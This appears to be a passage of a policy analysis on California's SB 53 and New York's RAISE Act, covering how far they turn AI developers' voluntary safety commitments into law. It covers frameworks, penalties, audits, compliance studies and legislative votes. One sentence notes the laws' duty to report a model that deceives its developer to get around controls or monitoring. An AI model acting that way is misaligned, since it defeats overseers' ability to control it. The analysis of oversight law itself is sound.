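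The duty to report critical safety incidents is narrower than it sounds, because the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a leading model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would apparently have nothing to report under either law. The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025, New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have covered such a theft if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The final definition does include one kind of event even if nobody has been harmed. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

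The laws also add a new requirement to report on the risks of internal use. AI companies use their own models heavily before releasing them, and outsiders usually know little about it. A large developer must now send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks of this use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the company chooses the alternative schedule, while in New York the new office has to agree to it. Both states exempt the summaries from public records requests. The Seoul signatories had said that they would share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including their home governments. But an American company's home government is the federal government, not a state, and the signatories expressed only a general willingness to share, without committing to regular reports.

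Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments mention whistleblowers. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The term covers only the small group of employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of law and so now covers reports that a large developer has breached its framework. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

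The claim that the bills only wrote existing promises into law was inaccurate, because both bills added requirements to report to the state and California's also added provisions about employees. Opponents could fairly have pointed this out, but they would have had a harder time arguing that the additions were onerous, since most of them require a company to file documents that a careful company would already have drafted for its own managers.

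### The missing promise not to deploy

The most demanding promise companies made in Seoul was that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. The UK government included this promise in its press release, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains it.

Item 4 comes closest. It requires a company to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy". If a company carries out this review as described, finds that the risk is above its own threshold, and releases the model anyway, it violates SB 53 only if its framework ruled out the release.

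METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks it compared. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so any of those nine companies that counts as a large developer is legally bound by its condition for as long as the condition stays in the document. The other three frameworks have no such condition to enforce. SB 53 therefore enforces the Seoul promise only against companies that repeated it in their frameworks, even though every Seoul signatory made it.

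New York's June 2025 text instead barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of ...", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. This did not quite match the Seoul promise either. A company could set its threshold so high that a model able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus stayed below it. Releasing that model would keep the company's Seoul promise, but the attorney general could have sued the company under the June text. Another company could set a very cautious threshold and release a model slightly above it. That would break its Seoul promise, but a court might well have found the risk reasonable.

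The Seoul promise also extends to developing a model, whereas the June text would have let a company train any model. But the June text defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model for purposes other than developing, testing or legal compliance, so a company could not have avoided the ban just by keeping its use of a dangerous model internal.

The June text had two further provisions that California's law lacks. It required developers to implement "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk, and it let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, which could have stopped a release before anyone was harmed. SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties.

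The chapter amendment removed the ban, the safeguards duty and the injunction clause. New York's only remaining prohibition on deployment is administrative. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement, which names its owners and contacts, and pays its share of the new office's costs.

A legislature could have written the Seoul promise into law faithfully, without New York's "unreasonable risk" test, by requiring each large developer to state the conditions under which it would hold a model back and to hold it back when those conditions arose. Companies would still have chosen their own thresholds, as they did in Seoul. Neither legislature enacted such a clause, so the phrase "codifies these voluntary commitments" was least accurate for the commitment that would have been the most expensive for a company to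 keep.

### How SB 53 binds a company to its own document

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and the penalty section lists failure to comply with it as a separate violation. The attorney general doesn't have to show that the breach hurt anyone, or even that it made a model more dangerous.

The duty to comply covers only the framework, which the act defines as a set of protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. It probably doesn't cover promises that companies make in blog posts, interviews and other policies. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to split an ambitious framework into a short document for the state and a longer one that remains voluntary.

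The ban on false statements partly closes this gap. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements, wherever they appear, about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. But a broken promise is hard to treat as a false statement. If a company sincerely promises in January to run a test and decides in June not to, what it said in January was arguably true at the time.

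The ban has an exception for statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions have to hold, so an honest but careless executive can't use it. The exception covers only statements. If a company fails to run a promised test because of a scheduling mistake, the exception may excuse its announcement that the test took place, but not its failure to run the test.

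SB 53 lets a company redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The June 2025 New York text would have let the attorney general see the protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. SB 53 has no such clause, so California's attorney general would presumably have to use ordinary investigative powers to get the full text.

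Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. Competitors, customers and advocacy groups can't, although an employee who suffers retaliation can sue under the whistleblower sections. The penalties also apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty section sets no fine for failing to do so.

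SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005%. The act doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so the attorney general might argue that five skipped tests are five violations while the company argues that they are one. New York's final penalties are $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million, or less than 0.6% of a year's revenue, for each later one. The chapter amendment cut them from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

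### A company that skips a promised test

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that an independent laboratory will spend four weeks testing every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The company plans to release a model on 1 June, but in late May it is behind a competitor and decides to skip the testing.

If the company releases the model without changing its framework, it has failed to comply and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. It must also publish a transparency report by the release date, summarising how far outside evaluators were involved. If the company admits that they weren't, it has published evidence of its own violation. If it claims that they were, it has made a false statement, a second violation that raises the maximum penalty to $2 million. The act also penalises a report that omits this summary.

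Now suppose the company first deletes the promise from its framework, on 31 May, and then releases the model on 1 June with a truthful report that no outsiders tested it. It has until 30 June to publish the new framework and a justification. If it meets that deadline, it seems to owe no penalty. The act doesn't require the justification to be good, nobody has to approve it, and "our competitors have stopped doing this" would probably be enough. The company also doesn't have to mark what it changed, so readers may have to compare the old and new documents line by line.

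The attorney general might dispute this reading and argue that the old promise binds the company until it publishes the new text. The act requires a company to comply with and publish the same framework, and throughout June the only framework on the company's website would still promise four weeks of outside testing. The company would reply that the legislature must have given it 30 days for some purpose, and that the act sets a deadline for publishing a change but no waiting period before the change takes effect. The company's reading seems more natural, but the wording doesn't settle the question.

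If the company releases the model on 1 June and deletes the promise on 2 June, the deletion comes too late, because the act has no provision for curing a breach afterwards. The company would be tempted to claim that it had decided on the change in May. Its emails and minutes would be important evidence, as would employees willing to talk about them.

Item 6 requires the framework to describe how the company revisits and updates it, so a company can use the framework to restrict its own later changes. If the document says that the board must approve every change, a product manager can't cancel the laboratory's contract and call that an amendment. If it says that the company will announce every change two weeks before acting on it, the manoeuvre of 31 May becomes a violation. But a company doesn't have to make either promise, and one that expects to need the flexibility has a reason not to.

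The 30-day clause is one of the closest matches between the Seoul text and the law, and it is also why the law does so little to restrain a determined company.

### Whether consumer law already covered broken promises

After the 2024 veto, Wiener complained that nobody could enforce the labs' commitments. That may have been too strong. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and the states have similar laws. Four days after the 2023 White House ceremony, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) that the FTC could already enforce the new pledges.

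Kelley Drye based its argument on earlier FTC cases. The FTC had brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, voluntary programmes that set standards for how American companies handled Europeans' personal data. It had also challenged false claims about following the advertising industry's own rules. In one case the firm links to, Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 to settle charges that it had misrepresented its privacy practices to users of Apple's Safari browser. That is more than 22 times SB 53's cap for a violation, although Google faced such a penalty because it was already under an FTC order.

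Vague wording would not have been a complete defence, because the FTC looks at a statement's overall impression on a reasonable consumer. Kelley Drye accepted that many of the White House pledges were vague or concerned the future, but thought the FTC could act on some at once, including the promises to test systems and report publicly on their capabilities.

The FTC has since applied the same principle to AI companies' promises about data. It told companies that sell access to models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

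Deception law applies less clearly to safety frameworks than to privacy policies. As the International Center for Law & Economics notes in comments on the FTC's powers over AI, deception ordinarily requires a material representation, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. People who hand over their data care what a company does with it. It is less clear that someone who pays for a chatbot to help with spreadsheets chose it because the developer promised four weeks of biological testing, or has ever heard of the framework containing that promise. The testing mainly protects people who aren't customers. A bank or hospital that studied the framework before signing a contract would have stronger evidence that the promise influenced its decision.

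Enforcement also depends on which cases the FTC chooses to pursue. Holland & Knight (2026) says the commission has moved from broad theories about harmful AI tools towards concrete misrepresentations. A false claim that a named laboratory tested a model would probably qualify, but a broken promise of "appropriate external testing" might not.

State attorneys general have been more active. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over its marketing of ChatGPT as safe (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and eight states brought consumer protection suits that October (Phillips, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, 2026). California's own case is the closest to the subject of SB 53. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (November 2026) alleges that OpenAI falsely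 assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control. The caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The allegations are unproven, but the state evidently thinks it can use general law against misleading claims about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 still makes such cases easier to bring. The attorney general can penalise a breach of a framework without finding a consumer who read, believed or cared about it. The act also requires large developers to make promises, whereas under consumer law alone a company was safest promising nothing. It leaves other remedies intact, so the state can sue under both laws, and SB 53's $1 million cap doesn't limit what the state can recover under consumer law. The sponsors were right that existing law left a gap, though it was smaller than the word "voluntary" suggests.

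However, consumer law does little about the company that deletes its promise on 31 May. Once the company has told customers that it has ended outside testing, it is no longer deceiving them about the next model.

### Who checks

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the act a good first step but objected that it provides no systematic way to find out whether companies comply. The attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion, so the group expected enforcement only in fairly egregious cases. It cited a report by Newsom's working group, which said transparency was insufficient without independent verification.

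The group also objected that SB 53 sets no minimum standard, writing that nothing in the act prevents a large company from saying, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. This criticism is mostly right but slightly overstated. The act defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a page announcing that a company has no protocols doesn't obviously meet that definition. A court might also consider the instruction to interpret the act liberally in light of its purposes. But a company could satisfy the definition with very thin protocols. New York's requirement to describe things "in detail" should make thin documents somewhat harder to defend.

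Supporters of the act can reply that publication lets other people check the promises, and Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that it allows the public and independent experts to criticise what companies do. How well this works depends on the promise. A promise of outside testing is fairly easy to check, because the testing laboratory knows whether it received the model and can contradict a false report. Journalists can also compare a framework with the transparency report for a new model, or with last year's version.

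Promises about what happens inside a company are much harder for outsiders to check. They can't see whether engineers have secured the weights as the framework describes, or whether a summary of test results leaves out the worst one. Developers send their summaries of risk from internal use to the state in confidence. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly reports on safety incidents, and the attorney general will do the same for whistleblower reports. Both must anonymise and aggregate the information, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

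Auditors could examine information the public can't see, but neither the California nor the New York law requires independent audits of compliance (Cooley, 2026). Illinois's governor, however, signed a law on 6 July 2026 that requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

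Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, has tried to add something similar in New York. In May 2026 he introduced New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10373* (2026), under which a verifier would report each year on whether a developer had followed its framework. The verifier would see unredacted documents, check whether the redactions were legitimate, and point out where the framework was too vague to assess. The developer could not make the verifier's payment depend on the result, and the verifier would have to publish a summary.

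This would go beyond what companies promised in Seoul, where they agreed only to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all", in checking whether they followed their frameworks. On the same day, Gounardes introduced a second bill, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), to address the lack of a minimum standard. It would have the new state office write rules by July 2028 requiring frameworks to be good enough to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". That test is close to the one in the release ban New York had just repealed, but it would apply to the content of a company's framework rather than directly to the decision to release a model.

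## Whether developers had made and kept the promises before the laws

Wiener told the Assembly's privacy committee in September 2025 that the large labs had "all made those commitments", according to the CalMatters transcript, and the companies named in his press releases had. Bores had gone further that spring, saying that companies were in many cases already doing what his bill would require, though this was much more true of some companies than others.

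### Who had published a framework

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four joined later. They had until the Paris summit on 10 February 2025 to publish a safety framework. In March, METR counted twelve companies with one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Magic and Nvidia had joined late, so ten of the original sixteen had published a framework, or nine excluding xAI's, which was only a draft.

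METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, names six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had written one for AI that runs on a user's device. Both companies earn far more than SB 53's revenue threshold, but each would count as a large frontier developer only if it also trained a frontier model.

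METR's December 2025 update listed the same twelve companies, so the count was also twelve in September, when the legislature passed SB 53. The main change in between was that xAI replaced its draft with a final version in August. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts the other eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, as having failed to honour the commitment. Wiener named none of those eight, so their absence hardly weakens his argument.

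The companies had promised to do more than publish a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported nine days after the deadline that ten of the original sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Meta was one of the ten, although it had published a framework. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. These grades are one advocacy group's opinion, and a more lenient grader might have judged Meta less harshly. But the group also found that risk thresholds were vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. That finding is hard to attribute to strict grading, because under the Seoul text it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

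### What companies could show for the White House commitments

The most careful test of developers' conduct, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers the older set of promises. It scored the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside red-teamers or has a programme to detect insider threats. A company got the point for an indicator only if documents it had itself released by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

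Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Two people scoring by coin flip would have agreed about half the time, so this rate is respectable but not excellent. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. For example, it is hard to say what would count as failing to "advance privacy".

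OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67%. IBM got 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, and Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI 37%. Apple came last with 13%, though it also had the least time. The average was 53%. The four companies that Wiener named averaged 77%, so there was public evidence that they had done roughly three-quarters of what they had promised.

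The missing quarter included some of the promises that matter most for catastrophic risk. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every kind of risk the commitments listed, and only they had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. On protecting model weights, eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats. The average for that commitment was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one place, but its counts of company scores fit only the lower figure.)

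Some of the high scores were easy to get. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because those without models that generate audio or images got the points automatically. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps them sell the models.

A company could score zero in this study without having broken its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never said they would publish proof, and a company with excellent security might prefer not to describe it. Wang and colleagues were also generous in places, crediting Meta with protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores could therefore be too low or too high, and the security scores are probably the least reliable.

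However, the lack of public evidence matters to the codification argument even where a company was privately keeping its promises, because SB 53 would have required it to start publishing an account of what it had done.

### How much the frameworks promised

A company can keep its promises by promising very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the organisation SaferAI assessed how much the twelve published frameworks committed each company to do. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (mostly through safeguards and security), and governance.

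Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. It scored 0% if it did not mention the subject, 25% for sparse details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% or more for a thorough one. "We may consider" earned less than "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. The scores are published with supporting quotations and reasons, so companies can dispute them.

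The table gives the results, along with the White House scores of the eight companies that appear in both studies.

| Company | White House score | Framework score | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | – | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
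| Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | – | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | – | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | – | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median of the twelve | – | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
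| Best clause on every criterion | – | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

Anthropic's 34% compares its written commitments with what a nuclear operator might be expected to write down, a benchmark that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. It does not measure the share of promises Anthropic kept. The bottom row is a fairer standard. A company that copied the best existing clause on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Even that may overstate what is possible, because on 16 of the 65 criteria the best clause came from outside the five leading developers. It is easier to promise drastic action over a dangerous model if you don't expect to build one.

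The gap is widest in governance, where the companies' best clauses combined would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies can copy audits, risk officers and board committees from banking, so a lack of know-how hardly justifies the low scores. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. G42 promised annual outside audits of its compliance, and Anthropic promised roughly annual outside reviews, but only of whether it had followed its procedures.

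Other gaps affect whether anyone could enforce the frameworks. No company reached 25% on defining its acceptable level of risk in terms an outsider could verify. Most used phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, and often did not make clear who had the final say. Nine companies scored zero on committing to look for kinds of risk not yet identified.

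The study has limits, most of which it acknowledges. It scored documents rather than behaviour, so a company with strong practices and a short framework would do badly. It also checked whether a process was present, not whether it was any good, so a company could earn credit for a threshold set far too high. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The rankings in the middle are fragile. SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of conduct, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

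Self-assessments are even less useful. In a November 2025 summary of eight companies' progress on the Seoul commitments, the Future of Life Institute listed the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI as "substantially implemented", based on their survey answers. It listed OpenAI's implementation as in progress and the extent of Google DeepMind's and Meta's as unclear. xAI is also the company that scored 5% for its promises on safeguards and security. Both ratings could be right, since a framework that requires little is easy to implement in full.

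### Late reports, missed dates and clauses about rivals

xAI supplied the clearest lapses. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, responded to critics that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. That may well be so, but the promise had been to share the results, and the company did not publish a model card until August.

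xAI had also said in its February draft that it planned to release a revised framework within three months, and it took six. The wait did not improve the document. In February the company had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in August it wrote only that it "may" give outside red teams fuller versions of its publications. A commitment to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that it may notify them. The draft's specific capability thresholds disappeared, and according to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 had already exceeded them on cybersecurity tests. They found no clear justification for the changes.

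With Google and OpenAI, the problem was disagreement over when a report was due. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card some weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, its equivalent of a model card, and said none was needed because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

OpenAI's answer is reasonable if the model added no new risk, but it left the company to decide whether that was so. SB 53 replaces that judgement with a definition based on computing power. The law would also have made Google's answer harder to give. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the July 2025 bill, a report was due by the time a developer made a new model available to others, unless it did so mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company would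 struggle to use that exception for a model it was offering to paying subscribers.

Anthropic, which led the framework scores, changed a promise shortly before it would have applied. On 14 May 2025 it revised its policy so that the security standard for its more dangerous models no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to systems that handle the model weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Anthropic disclosed the revision in the policy's changelog, and few companies could confidently stop a determined insider of that kind. Still, the change resembles the last-minute deletion of a promise that SB 53 does not prevent.

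Some frameworks contained exceptions. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It argued that certain safeguards benefit society much less unless everyone building comparably capable systems uses them. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable", which leaves a company much room to decide that security costs too much.

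In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

The companies' reasoning has some merit, because withholding help with a cyberattack protects fewer people if anyone can already get the same help from a rival's model. But the Seoul promise not to deploy had no exception for what rivals did, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the whole industry. Suppose company A drops a safeguard, and company B then drops most of the same safeguard while staying slightly stricter than A. If A has a similar clause, it could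 cite B's change to justify weakening its safeguards further. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process but might not stop it. SB 53 would enforce such a clause as written, so a company that used it properly would be complying with its framework.

### Why the lapses helped both sides

Before the laws, companies had promised a lot and delivered somewhat less. The sponsors' case depended on this mixed record, because there would have been little reason to pass a law if every promise had been kept, and it would have been hard to call the law a light touch if no developer had kept its promises. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said that most of the covered companies already publicly shared the documents SB 53 would require, "albeit inconsistently", and that some companies seemed to ignore their voluntary commitments. In the same month, Senator Scott Wiener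 credited only "several" California developers with industry-leading safety practices, a more careful claim than the one he made to Dixon in committee.

An opponent could have used the same lapses to attack the reassurance about cost, which was true only of companies that had kept their promises. How much the others would have to change depends on the duty. SB 53 requires, for example, an anonymous reporting channel for employees. Anthropic, G42 and Microsoft had already promised one for reports that they were breaching their own policies, and xAI had promised to protect whistleblowers. Most of the other companies said little about the subject in their frameworks, though they may have covered it elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that of the companies it assessed, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and only after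 press reports about the policy's restrictive terms.

A company with a thin record has more new work to do under SB 53, but a company with a firm framework has more ways to break the law, because SB 53 enforces each company's own words. xAI would have breached its February draft framework if it had waited a week to notify the police, but it is hard to see how the same delay could breach the August text. Anthropic's promise of roughly annual outside reviews is easy to check, so the company could easily be penalised for missing one. On this view, the companies with the best scores had the least to change but also the most to lose from a mistake, at least until they revised their frameworks.

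Developers were unlikely to make the full argument about cost, because they would have had to tell the legislature that the law was a burden since they had not been doing what they promised. Trade associations could have made the argument for them, but would have had to admit the same thing about their members. The complaints that Transformer reported were about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, and most were voiced in Wiener's office rather than in public.

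## California: positions, amendments and votes on SB 53

The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May 2025, but the bill was then much smaller than the one Newsom signed. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the spring version protected employees who reported dangers at AI companies and set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. It did not require anyone to publish a safety framework. Wiener added that requirement on 8 July, the day before he announced that the bill codified the companies' voluntary commitments.

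The 37–0 vote is therefore no evidence that senators supported the framework duties. It is easy to misread as support because the Assembly's privacy committee printed it at the top of its analyses of the expanded bill. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's 12–0 vote is not evidence of support for the duties either, because it took place a week before the bill was expanded. Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 53* (2025) dates the committee vote to 1 July and shows nine Democrats and three Republicans in favour.

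### The votes on the expanded bill

The dates and totals below come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), which reproduces the legislature's own history of the bill.

| Date in 2025 | Who voted | Result | What the bill contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Senate | 37–0 | Whistleblower protection and CalCompute |
| 1 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 12–0 | The same |
| 16 July | Assembly privacy committee | 10–0 | Framework duties, with audits from 2030 |
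| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–1 | Framework duties, with the audits about to go |
| 11 September | Assembly privacy committee | 12–1 | The final text |
| 12 September | Assembly | 59–7 | The final text |
| 13 September | Senate | 29–8 | The final text |

The Assembly voted 59–7 for SB 53 on 12 September, according to the bill's official history, which cites a page of the Assembly's journal. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) confirms this figure. It names all 59 members who voted yes, and with the seven who voted no and the 14 who did not vote, they account for all 80 seats. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), whose staff briefed senators before their final vote, reported 45–7. The staff finished their analysis at 10:23 that night and noted that they did not have the roll call. They had probably seen an early count, before another 14 members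 recorded yes votes.

There is a smaller discrepancy in the records of the 16 July committee vote. Bloomberg Law reported it that day as 9–0, which the official history also lists, but LegiScan's list of roll calls and the committee's later analysis both give 10–0. One member may have voted late.

The Senate's committees considered the bill only between March and May, before the framework duties were added, so none of them examined those duties. Senators first voted on the duties around midnight on 12 September, when they had to accept or reject the Assembly's changes as a whole. At least five of the eight who voted no had supported the spring version, since all but three senators had voted for it.

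Alexandra Macedo, an Assembly Republican, voted for the whistleblower bill on 1 July. She did not vote on the expanded bill on 16 July, according to the privacy committee's July roll call. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) shows that she cast the only vote against it on 11 September. Dixon, the Republican vice chair who had asked whether nefarious actors would obey the law, voted for it every time.

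Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, had not voted for SB 1047 because she worried it would drive innovation out of the state. At the July hearing, according to a CalMatters transcript, she complained that the committee had been given about a week to review the new material and that its staff had needed 53 pages to analyse it. She voted yes, but told Wiener to spend the next two months resolving his differences with the opposition and to make sure the governor could support the result. She voted yes again in September, after he had made large concessions. Those concessions may have won a few votes like hers. The margins were wide enough that the bill would probably have passed the Assembly without them, but Newsom's signature was less certain.

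### Support from Anthropic and the sponsors

Anthropic was the only leading developer among the registered supporters, most of which were advocacy groups, unions and AI safety organisations. It endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reprinted Anthropic's letter in its analysis for the 11 September hearing.

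Anthropic wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy and system cards as examples, and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had taken similar approaches. Anthropic, which would have to obey the law, was making the codification argument, and it went further than Wiener had by describing what companies did as well as what they had promised. Its description of itself was mostly fair, since it had one of the two best records on the White House commitments and the highest-scoring framework. Its description of the other companies was more generous, since some of them had published late or incomplete reports only months earlier.

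The company also wanted its own practices to become compulsory because, it warned, without the bill competition might tempt labs to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" just as their models were becoming more powerful. This is the race Bores described between Company A and Company B, as seen by one of the competitors. The warning also qualifies the reassurance in the same letter. If competition might push companies to abandon a practice, a law that stops them from doing so could eventually burden them considerably, even if it has little effect on them when it passes.

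Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill. It did not publicly endorse the July version of SB 53, which would have required audits, so its endorsement is evidence of support only for the bill as amended.

The Secure AI Project, one of the sponsoring groups, made the same case with a coalition of advocacy groups in a letter that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reprinted. They described the duty to publish and follow a safety protocol as "in line with voluntary commitments that companies have already made" and said the bill's demands on large companies were minimal compared with what they were already doing voluntarily. That was probably true of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it was an exaggeration for xAI, which had released Grok 4 that summer without the evaluation results it had promised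 to share.

### What the other developers said

Near the end of the September hearing, Dixon asked Wiener why the large platforms were not taking a position. Wiener said he couldn't speak for them and pointed out that they hadn't come, according to the CalMatters transcript. The committee's lists of supporters and opponents do not include OpenAI, Google, Meta or Microsoft.

Google and Meta belong to the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which opposed SB 53 unless amended, and Microsoft belongs to the Business Software Alliance, which opposed it outright. But a trade association's position is a compromise among its members, some of whom may care little about the bill, so the CCIA's letter is not a reliable list of Google's objections.

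In a letter of 12 August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Wiener argued that California could safely require what the companies had already promised to do, but OpenAI argued that the similar duties it had already accepted elsewhere could safely count as compliance.

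OpenAI's proposal had some appeal, since writing three versions of the same document doesn't make anyone safer. But a federal agreement might cover only testing and leave out incident reports, whistleblower protections and the duty to publish. California would also have relied on other governments to notice when a company broke its commitments. The legislature accepted a small part of the idea. The September text lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules as a substitute for California's incident reporting requirements if they are at least as strict. Signing the European code does not give a company any exemption.

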